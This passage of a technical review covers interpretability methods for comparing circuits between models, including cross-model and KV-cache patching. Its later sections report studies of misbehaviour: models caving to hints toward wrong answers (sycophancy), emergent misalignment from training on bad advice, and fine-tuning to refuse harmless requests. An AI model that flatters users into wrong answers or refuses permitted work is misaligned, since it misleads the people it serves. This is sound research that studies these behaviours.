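Comparing activations avoids matching heads altogether. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, gave 24 models the same 2,048 web texts and recorded the residual stream at each text's last token after every layer. The vectors of different models have different lengths and axes, so they compared which texts each layer treats as similar. If $N_f(x)$ is the set of ten texts whose vectors are closest to that of text $x$ in layer $f$, the similarity of layers $f$ and $g$ is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

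$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|N_f(x) \cap N_g(x)|}{10}.$$

The value would be about 0.5% by chance. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama shared none with layer 10 of Llama, but six with layer 40 of Gemma.

In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike than other layers. If the head in A is halfway through the network, the middle layers of B are therefore the first place to look for its counterpart. Relative depth is only a rough guide, since layer 10 of Llama is 31% of the way through that model and layer 20 of Gemma is 48% of the way through.

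The result also depends on the text. On random strings of characters, similar depth no longer predicted similarity between layers. Gemma 2 9B and its instruct version matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Wolfram and Schein suggest that later layers may do the work that instruction tuning targets, or that Google may have trained only those layers. Either way, measuring similarity on ordinary text could miss the difference that matters for following instructions.

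Similar activations are weak evidence that two models have similar attention circuits. One of the 24 models, Falcon Mamba, has no attention heads, yet it also fits the pattern. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable across retrained copies than the heads were, so different sets of heads can evidently add up to similar residual streams.

### Does the attention architecture determine the circuit?

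In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of the attention layers affects how concentrated a circuit is. Every head in standard multi-head attention has its own queries, keys and values, whereas grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

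Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen 2.5 models, which use the grouped one. The table shows how many ablations it took to destroy 80% of performance, choosing the most damaging heads first:

| | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
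| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The text of the paper gives eight instead of one for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model.)

The contrast is large, and parameter count doesn't explain it. But ablations may not be comparable between the two families. Venkatesh explains the concentration by noting that removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. If the ablations worked this way, six of them in Qwen 2.5 7B could disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Qwen's induction circuit might then be no more concentrated than Pythia's.

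The most important head in the two larger Qwen models was in the first layer, both for the indirect-object task and for factual recall. Ablating that head destroyed performance, but every later layer depends on the first, so this doesn't show that the circuit for the task is there. Ablating random heads in the middle layers did no damage, but a better control would test whether the first-layer ablation also ruins unrelated tasks. The induction results for Pythia 160M are also odd. The model's predictions on repeated sequences were far worse than random guessing, although Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its indirect-object circuit.

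Even if the concentration is real, grouped-query attention may not be the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could show whether it is responsible. Gemma 2 2B also uses grouped-query attention, but its strong induction heads are spread over at least four layers. This doesn't directly contradict the ablation results, because nobody counted how many of those heads the model needs.

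A similar suggestion concerns multi-head latent attention, in which all heads of a layer derive their keys and values from one compressed vector. In a model of this type with 192 heads, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found five induction heads, all in layer 12. The proposed explanation is that the shared vector makes it efficient for them to be in one layer, but the experiment didn't test this.

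### Comparing numbers in six models

Bhardia and colleagues, in a paper for a student research workshop, asked whether models from different families compare numbers in the same way. Their six models all answered at least 98% of questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly. Swapping the two numbers reverses the answer, which makes a clean pair of prompts for activation patching. The table shows the recovery for the two most important heads in each model:

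| | Highest | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the two heads are in layer 24 and both receive information from head 20.12. Qwen 3 1.7B has a similar arrangement in layers 15 and 17. Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, the "yes" and "no" prompts separated only after the layer with the important heads. In Llama and Gemma, they began to separate before that layer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads produce the answer in Qwen, while in the other two families the computation starts earlier and is spread across many components.

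The recovery values support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head stands out at least as clearly as Qwen 2.5 7B's. The evidence for Llama therefore comes mainly from the plots. These show only two directions, so the answer could already be in Qwen's earlier layers along a direction that varies less. Llama also receives the numbers in larger pieces, which could change the computation regardless of how its attention layers work. The researchers did not trace paths in Llama or Gemma because they found no clear set of heads to trace, and they acknowledge a distributed circuit may exist there.

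### Testing for a shared algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call a description of a model's algorithm an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

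Nobody can list all the implementations, so they sample some by altering components outside a model's circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. The test then repeats these steps:

1. Create two variants of each model.
2. Check whether the first model's two variants have more similar activations to each other than one of them has to a variant of the second model. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, in both directions.
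3. Do the same with the models exchanged.

If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its sibling only about half the time. With $s$ such cases in $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right|.$$

The congruity is 0.9 if siblings are closer in 110 of the 200 comparisons from 100 rounds, and 0.1 if they are closer in 190.

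To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 between sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score can also indicate how different two algorithms are.

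On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.73 among Pythia models, 0.92 among GPT-2 models and 0.13 between the families. These scores agree with earlier circuit studies, including their finding that the copy-suppression heads had opposite effects. But two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than the others, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

The test was also easier to interpret in the calibration, because networks with the same algorithm differed in almost everything else. The GPT-2 variants were all the same trained model with minor parts altered, so they had reasons besides a shared algorithm to resemble each other more than they resembled Pythia. Shared weights can't fully explain the high scores, since GPT-2 Small and Medium have different weights and still scored high. But models within a family share training data and a tokeniser, which could partly explain the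 low score between families. The method also requires finding each model's circuit first, to know which components to alter.

Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only within certain limits. In simplified form, one of their results is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}.$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of implementations, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations. Each $\kappa$ is the largest difference between two implementations of the same interpretation. A vague interpretation allows very different implementations, which makes $\kappa$ large and the guarantee weak.

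Whether two circuits are the same depends on how detailed the description is. If the description is only "reads the sentence and outputs the right name", every model that does the task has the same algorithm, but no two separately trained models do if it includes every weight. A useful claim falls between these extremes. It lists the steps, such as finding the names, ruling out the repeated one and copying the other, and specifies which changes to each step should alter the answer, and how. If both models respond as predicted, the claim holds at that level of detail, even if the models differ at a finer one.

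### From different circuits to different answers

A difference between circuits doesn't imply a difference in behaviour. Sun and Toneva's 600 networks used six algorithms between them, yet each network got at least 96% of the lists right. Pythia 160M's performance on the indirect-object task likewise remained stable while its heads changed functions. Finding that A and B use different heads, or even different algorithms, therefore doesn't show whether the difference affects their answers to the 400 prompts.

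Models that share an algorithm can also give different answers. For instance, two models with the same induction circuit can predict different tokens if their heads weight partial matches differently. Comparing only the steps of the algorithm would not reveal this difference.

Two models can also behave differently because the same kind of attention head receives different inputs. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of whichever earlier name the preceding layers strongly favour, so the name they suppress depends on those layers. If two models differ in this way, replacing the head would not make their answers agree, because the difference arises in earlier layers.

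### What a convincing comparison has to show

A convincing comparison of two unrelated models has to connect a specific difference in their circuits to the difference in their answers. It should use the same search method on both models and disable the same number of query heads in each ablation, and the difference between the models should exceed the variation within each one. Retrained copies of each model would be an even better baseline, but developers of large models rarely provide them.

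The comparison also needs a quantity that means the same thing in both models. Suppose the final step adds 2.0 to the logit difference between "bleu" and "blue" in A and 0.8 in B. These numbers are comparable if both models treat the two words as single tokens. The activations that produce them can't be compared directly, because the two residual streams have no common axes. *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes that features learned separately for each model have no built-in correspondence, so using learned features doesn't automatically solve this problem.

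An intervention then has to show that this quantity matters. Researchers can't simply insert A's activations into B, but they can strengthen B's own signal until the step contributes 2.0, as it does in A, and weaken A's until it contributes 0.8, as it does in B. If this step explains the difference, strengthening the signal in B should bring its rate of French answers close to A's 82%, and weakening it in A should bring that model's rate close to B's 66%. Strengthening unrelated heads by the same amount should have much less effect. If the changes affect both models but the gap remains, the models share a mechanism and something else explains their different answers.

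Even this would explain how the two models differ, but not what caused the difference. Unrelated models differ in data, size, tokeniser and architecture at the same time, so any of these could have weakened the step in B. To attribute the weakness to grouped-query attention, for instance, researchers would need to compare several models trained with it and several without, all on the same data.

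## Moving activations between a model and its fine-tuned version

Two models are easier to compare when one is a fine-tuned version of the other. Fine-tuning keeps the architecture and the tokeniser, so each attention head in one model has a counterpart in the other, and both models split a prompt into the same tokens. Fine-tuning also starts from the original weights, so the two residual streams largely keep the same axes. Researchers can therefore record an activation in one model, insert it at the same place in the other and measure how the output changes.

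It is still worth checking that the two models' axes match. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, exchanged activations between base and instruct models from five families. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible hardly changed the main result, from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. Another check is to patch a model's activations back into the same model, which should change nothing.

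### The entity-tracking study

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this technique as cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. It uses the same prompt in both models, whereas activation patching within one model uses two different prompts.

They wanted to know why training on arithmetic makes a model better at keeping track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". The list names the object before the box, so the model can't answer by continuing a repeated phrase.

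They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna's training data were user conversations, while Goat and FLoat both learned from arithmetic problems. FLoat's training changed the full weights. Goat's used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. Their number is the rank of the correction.

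Using path patching, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. Some heads work out where in the list the right box appears, others carry this position to the end of the prompt, and a last group, the value fetchers, uses it to attend to the object and copy it. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in all four models by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's:

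| | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got at most 1% right. Patching between different prompts also showed that the groups play the same roles in every model, so fine-tuning evidently kept the mechanism.

The circuit accounts for only part of the improvement. Its 72 heads do 7 points better in Goat than in Llama-7B, while the full model gained 16 points. A new search in Goat found a circuit of 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues call it approximately a superset of the original, although 18 of the original 72 heads are missing from the corresponding groups. When they ran Goat's circuit alone in Llama-7B, it reached 77%, compared with the full Llama-7B model's 66%. They suspect that some of Llama-7B's other heads make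 the right answer less likely. If so, fine-tuning may help partly by reducing this interference.

To find out which step had improved, they patched one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B. Patching only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that carry the position also helped substantially.

The first result does not show that the value fetchers' own weights changed. Value fetchers act last, so their outputs include the effects of any earlier improvement, and patching them would close the gap even if their weights were unchanged. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues more generally that patching activations between models identifies where information takes effect during inference, which may not be where the responsible weights are. The second result shows that some of the improvement arises before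 the value fetchers, so it is more informative about the source.

### Exchanging the KV cache

A fine-tuned model might behave differently because it processes the prompt differently or because it generates the answer differently. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found a way to separate the two. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through the KV cache, so one can let one model read the prompt and the other write the answer:

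1. Fine-tune an instruct model with LoRA until it shows a new behaviour.
2. Run one of the two models (the source) on a prompt and store its keys and values.
3. Let the other model (the target) generate an answer with its own weights while it attends to the source's cache.
4. Count how often the behaviour appears, then exchange source and target.

The source's cache replaced the target's at one of three levels: for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the whole prompt and each new answer token. At the highest level, both models process every new token. The target chooses the next token, and the source supplies the keys and values that later tokens attend to.

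The study used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B. (In the last of these, three quarters of the attention layers store a fixed-size summary of the text in place of separate keys and values, so the patch exchanges that summary.) Loos and Eberle trained each model on 12 behaviours, which they divide into three classes:

- **Conventions:** answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number.
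- **Dispositions:** agreeing with false claims, and three cases of emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports) leads to harmful answers on other subjects.
- **Capabilities:** extracting JSON records in a particular house style, turning English requests into trees of labels, and converting written Georgian or Hungarian into phonetic symbols.

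Conventions generally moved with the cache. When the original Qwen 2.5 read a German-trained model's cache for all but the last prompt token, it answered English prompts in German 94% to 99% of the time if the LoRA rank was at least 16. In the other direction, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it read the original model's cache. The most notable exception was lowercase writing in Qwen 2.5, which reached only about 48% in the original model. Dispositions also moved substantially, but mostly when the patch included the last prompt token. Capabilities generally didn't move, apart from partial success with phonetic symbols.

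Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes something like a steering signal into the prompt's representations, which activates a behaviour the original model can already produce. This fits the four conventions, all of which an explicit instruction in the prompt can produce about as well as training does. But the JSON house style appears only in the training data, so its key names and codes are new to the original model, and the fine-tuned model's cache apparently doesn't convey them.

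This finding concerns only what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache. A cache may still be able to hold a capability, since Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers trained a cache directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Other activations can carry a capability too. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching differences between the two models' activations in one layer raised the original model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%. Sixteen directions recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. But such a patch may insert results that the fine-tuned model has already computed for the problem.

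### Sufficient, relied upon, both or neither

The two directions show whether the fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the original model, and whether the fine-tuned model relies on that cache. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | Answering in German | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
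| **Cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment in Qwen, without the last prompt token | JSON extraction |

In the German case, the behaviour comes from the altered processing of the prompt. For JSON extraction, the fine-tuned weights have to be active while the model writes the answer.

Step-by-step reasoning in Llama can come from either the cache or the weights. This example is less striking because the original Llama already reasons step by step noticeably often, so some of the behaviour would remain after any patch.

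When the patch leaves out the last prompt token, Qwen needs both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights to be misaligned. The original model doesn't become misaligned when given the fine-tuned cache, and the fine-tuned model loses its misalignment without it. When the patch includes the last prompt token, misalignment resembles answering in German. The result therefore depends on which tokens the patch covers as well as on the behaviour.

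### The tokens that carry the behaviour

The importance of a single token led Loos and Eberle to extend the patch one position at a time. After each step they compared the target's next-token distributions with those of both unpatched models. If $D_O$ is the average KL divergence from the original model's distributions and $D_F$ the average from the fine-tuned model's, the measure is

$$s = \frac{D_O}{D_O + D_F}.$$

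It is 0 when the target predicts exactly like the original model and 1 when it predicts exactly like the fine-tuned one. With $D_O = 0.9$ and $D_F = 0.3$, it is 0.75.

In Qwen 2.5, the measure rose early for several conventions and dispositions, at some of the chat template's tokens and at the tokens for the name "Qwen" in the system prompt. Adding the user's words to the patch mostly changed little. The template tokens between the user's words and the answer had a further effect, moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions. Qwen 3.5 has no system prompt, and its measure was only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions when the fine-tuned cache reached to the end of the user's words. Nearly the whole shift therefore came from the nine template tokens that follow.

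These tokens are the same in every training example, while the user's words change. Loos and Eberle propose that training stores the behaviour at positions that are always present. They also cite an experiment on misaligned models in which restoring the original cache for everything before the user's question was enough to bring back aligned behaviour.

The measure depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so a target that has moved far from both models can get the same value as one close to both. It also uses fixed answers written by the source model, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the target would show the behaviour when writing freely. Still, the curves broadly agree with the behaviour rates at the three levels of coverage.

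The plain text recommended earlier makes a comparison between a base model and an instruct model fairer. But if the difference between the models depends on the template tokens, removing the template may remove the behaviour one wants to explain.

### Failures and dependence on training

Patching usually left the answers coherent, except when the fine-tuned models for labelled trees read the original model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. In that condition, 17% of the completions in Qwen 2.5, 34% in Llama and 41% in Qwen 3.5 ended in repetition loops, such as endless closing brackets. The patch partly broke these models, so their low scores don't show that they had gone back to behaving like the original.

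Some behaviours were rare even without a patch. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen 2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model did so 4.8% of the time when patched with the fine-tuned model's cache, so the patch transferred two thirds of a small effect. Each rate comes from only 43 to 150 prompts, with 20 answers per prompt, so small differences between rates mean little.

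The training recipe matters more. Loos and Eberle used a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for their main results. When they raised it to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the German-trained Qwen 2.5 still answered in German 86% of the time with the original model's cache. Its own cache was also still sufficient to make the original model answer in German, so the behaviour moved from the first outcome in the table to the second. Updating all the weights had a similar effect at much lower learning rates. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the fully fine-tuned model answered in German 97% of the time with the original's cache, while its own cache produced German in the original model only 21% of the time. At that point, answering in German depended on the weights during generation, as JSON extraction does.

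The four outcomes therefore classify particular training runs, and the same behaviour can fall under three of them. The results for capabilities were more stable. Even after fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the original model never produced a correct JSON record or label tree from the fine-tuned model's cache.

### From narrow training to ordinary post-training

Training a model to do one thing may also change it in an unusual way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) translated the differences between narrowly fine-tuned models' activations and those of their originals into words, and showed that the models differ even at the first tokens of unrelated text. Post-training for a real assistant mixes many tasks, so it doesn't necessarily change activations so uniformly.

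Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanged activations between released checkpoints instead, including the Apertus 1.5 8B base model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The models had to judge whether German textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. The score is $d'$, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 at chance and negative when the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. The table shows the effect of exchanging the residual stream after layer 16 of 32:

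| Positions exchanged | Fine-tuned model with base activations | Base model with fine-tuned activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| The summary | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| The question after it | 0.41 | −0.42 |

The tokens after the summary carry the whole difference at this depth, much as the last template tokens do in the narrow experiments. These prompts were plain text, so tokens between the user's text and the answer can carry a change from post-training even when they aren't template tokens. The summary still matters, because the question's tokens have already attended to it by layer 16, and in Apertus the summary's own activations carried part of the difference up to layer 12.

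The value of −0.42 is also a reason for caution, because it is far below the scores of both unpatched models. A hybrid can therefore do something neither model does alone. Laubrock notes that small disturbances can easily reorder the texts when judgements are this close to chance. Copyright prevents the release of the summaries, so others can't repeat this part of the study.

Zhou studied depth instead of position, by combining the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the logit difference between the fine-tuned model's preferred token and the base model's, with lower layers from $U$ and upper layers from $L$. If $B$ is the base model and $D$ its descendant, then

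$$C = \big[Y(D,D) - Y(D,B)\big] - \big[Y(B,D) - Y(B,B)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the descendant's upper layers on top of its own lower layers, and the second is their effect on top of the base model's lower layers. $C$ is near zero if the upper layers work equally well with either set.

For OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the two effects on mathematical prompts were 3.28 and 3.43 logits, so its upper layers had about the same effect without the matching lower layers. Across the five pairs of base and instruct models, the averages were 2.44 and 0.76, so most of the effect of the instruct models' upper layers depended on changes in earlier layers. A head that looks responsible for a difference may do little in the other model because its usual input is missing.

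The dependence varies with what the model has learned to respond to. Zhou trained two versions of a model to give identical answers in formats such as JSON, one with ordinary instructions and the other with invented codes such as "::DAX::". $C$ was higher with the codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen 3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two models can therefore produce the same answers while distributing the computation differently across their layers.

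### From positions to heads

Exchanging the whole cache at a token changes what every head in every layer can read there, so it locates the behaviour at certain positions but doesn't identify the heads involved. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) exchanges all the activations of one layer at a time between a base model and a preference-tuned one, which identifies a layer but not the heads within it.

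Suppose A is a fine-tuned version of B, and replacing B's cache for the template tokens with A's raises B's rate of French answers from 66% to 78%. This closes 12 points of the 16-point gap between the models. Some heads in A, possibly together with MLP layers, may write the preference for French into the template tokens, and other heads may read it from there when the answer begins. B's reading heads must already work well enough, since B answers in French more often with A's cache.

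To find the reading heads, one could swap the cache at those tokens one layer at a time, then one set of keys and values at a time. In models with grouped-query attention, this can't single out a head because several heads share each set. One could then patch individual heads' outputs at the position where the answer begins, as Prakash and colleagues did with groups of heads. To find the heads that write the preference, one must search separately at the template tokens, by patching head outputs from A into B there and checking whether B's cache then produces French.

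## Why some models give in to a hint at the wrong answer

A language model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B." This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when that makes the answer less accurate. In their October 2026 paper, Gupta and colleagues looked for the attention heads that cause these switches and tested whether post-training had created them. They then traced most of a difference between successive checkpoints to six layers.

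### Measuring the effect of a hint

The questions come from four public benchmarks. A cue is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The main experiments use four types:

- **Suggested answer:** the user says which option they think is right.
- **Prior commitment:** the prompt attributes a fake earlier answer to the model.
- **Distractor fact:** the prompt adds an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.
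- **Wrong few-shot example:** the same question appears earlier in the prompt with a wrong label.

A model caves when it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it. The caving rate is the share of such switches among the questions it answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility also counts smaller shifts. If $X$ is the cued option, it is

$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{cue}) - p(X \mid \text{no cue}).$$

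If a hint raises the probability of the wrong answer $X$ from 10% to 35% while the correct answer stays at 50%, the susceptibility is 0.25, although the model hasn't given in.

The models have 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and come from six families or training recipes: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Mistral (with its descendant Zephyr) and Tulu 3. Tulu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and applies SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, with a public checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2 has comparable checkpoints. The assistant versions gave in to the hint on 4% to 98% of the questions, depending on the model and the type of hint.

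### Finding the heads

To find the heads, Gupta and colleagues collected prompts on which a model caved. They patched heads one at a time at the last prompt token, taking the outputs from the same question without the cue, and counted how often the correct answer returned. After ranking the heads in a band of middle layers this way, they patched the highest-ranked ones together on other switches. This is the share that they reversed, across all four cue types:

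| | Top 8 heads | Top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The figure for Llama is slightly inflated, because a fifth of its test switches were also used to select the heads. In a fifth model, Gemma 2 2B, seven heads reversed 80% of the switches caused by suggested answers, the only type of cue tested. The mechanism is spread much more widely across heads in Qwen 2.5 14B, where even 16 heads left 42% of the switches in place.

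To check whether the eight heads were a mixture, with a few heads for each type of cue, the researchers selected heads using three cue types and tested them on the fourth. These heads reversed 81% to 98% of the switches in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B, so the cue types share most of their heads in these two models.

The study calls some of the heads readers and others writers. A reader attends most often to the letter of the cued option. Patching a writer reverses many switches, but a writer usually attends most to other tokens. There is only thin evidence that readers detect the hint and writers turn it into an answer, as the names suggest. The cued letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose that option. Even without a cue, the readers in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 attended most to that letter on 22% to 47% of the questions the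 model answered with it, compared with 4% of those it answered correctly.

The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma 2 2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only one when the writers kept their original outputs. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 switches, but only three when the writers kept their outputs. The writers therefore pass on the effects of many heads, not only the readers. In the other models, most of the readers had almost no effect on their own.

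No single head seems to be necessary either. In four of the five models, ablating the most effective head lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random one. One would expect this if other heads compensate.

### Did post-training create them?

If post-training had caused cue-following by changing these heads' weights, restoring the original weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the assistant model. They measured how often the model chose the cued option on a set of questions fixed in advance. In Tulu 3 after SFT, this share was 81% to 82% with the base weights and 80% without them. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

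As a control, the researchers copied the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the Llama base model, which raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%. Copying weights can therefore change the behaviour, so the lack of effect from copying the query and output weights of these six heads means that the relevant difference doesn't lie in those weights. It could still lie in the heads' inputs, since a copied head takes its input from the residual stream of its new model. Changes elsewhere in the network could also contribute to caving.

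Very little training can produce the behaviour in chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The resulting models chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tulu's SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads they had found in Meta's own assistant model undid 54% to 73% of the new models' switches to the cued option, while patching random heads undid at most 3%. Even training on 200 examples of code made the base model give in about as often as Tulu's SFT model.

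Putting eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question also had some effect, with no training at all. The table compares this with the same text stripped of its chat roles, on questions selected without regard to how any model answered them:

| | Correct without the cue | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 |
| Llama base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 |
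| Llama base, chat format, eight exchanges first | 25% | 0.14 |
| Llama base, chat format, same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT, chat format | 56% | 0.47 |

The base model already follows cues in plain text. In chat format it hardly answers the questions at all, so there is little for a cue to change. Generic training apparently teaches it to answer in this format, and as a side effect it follows cues there too. But the ability to answer is only part of the explanation. On 41 questions that the base model answered correctly with either version of the added text, it followed the cue on 46% when the text had chat roles and on none when it didn't. Only 11 of the 41 questions were distinct, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

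Adding a single vector to the base model had a similar effect to fine-tuning. The researchers took the average difference between the SFT and base models' activations at the last prompt token in layer 12, and added it to the base model's activations at the same token and layer. The base model then chose the cued option 87% of the time, compared with 18% when they added a random vector. The SFT model chose it 78% of the time. As with steering towards French, this result doesn't show that the SFT model produces the behaviour in the same way.

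### How the prompt format distorts the comparison

Researchers often compare a base model with its assistant version in chat format, because people use the assistant that way. For caving, this can give the wrong impression of what post-training did. The table shows caving rates on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue:

| | Plain text: base | Plain text: assistant | Chat: base | Chat: assistant |
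|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, post-training seems to make four of the six models give in to the hint far more. In plain text, Gemma 2 9B and Llama give in significantly less after post-training, and the change in Gemma 2 2B is within the noise. Of the four, only OLMo 2 still gives in more, and its increase isn't significant when measured from the text it generates instead of the logits of the option letters.

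The reversal happens because a model can cave only on questions it first answered correctly. Without a cue, the four base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format, which left between 31 and 51 questions for each comparison. Many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so a caving rate of 0% doesn't mean that a base model resists hints.

The chat figures still matter to anyone who uses these assistants, because the models do give in to hints in that format. But the plain-text figures rule out the explanation that alignment taught all these models to defer, because post-training made four of the six significantly more resistant when the format stayed the same.

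### What the last training stage changes

Comparing successive checkpoints of one assistant avoids most of this problem, because they use the same chat template. Gupta and colleagues compared each DPO checkpoint with the reinforcement-learning checkpoint trained from it, in Tulu 3 (8B and 70B) and OLMo 2 (7B, 13B and 32B). Susceptibility rose after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of these increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With suggested answers of varying strength, it rose by 0.075 in Tulu 3 8B and 0.074 in OLMo 2 7B, but only by 0.015 in OLMo 2 13B. The models' confidence on questions without a cue did not reliably fall.

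The exception was Tulu 3 70B, where the change was −0.001. Its released reinforcement-learning update changed the weights 45 times less than the 8-billion-parameter model's update did, so this isn't good evidence that large models are immune.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers exchanged attention patterns between the two checkpoints in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same prompt and record their attention patterns.
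2. Run one checkpoint again, but in six chosen layers replace every head's pattern, at every position, with the other checkpoint's (the donor's).
3. Let the receiving checkpoint compute everything else with its own weights.
4. Measure how far its susceptibility has moved towards the donor's.

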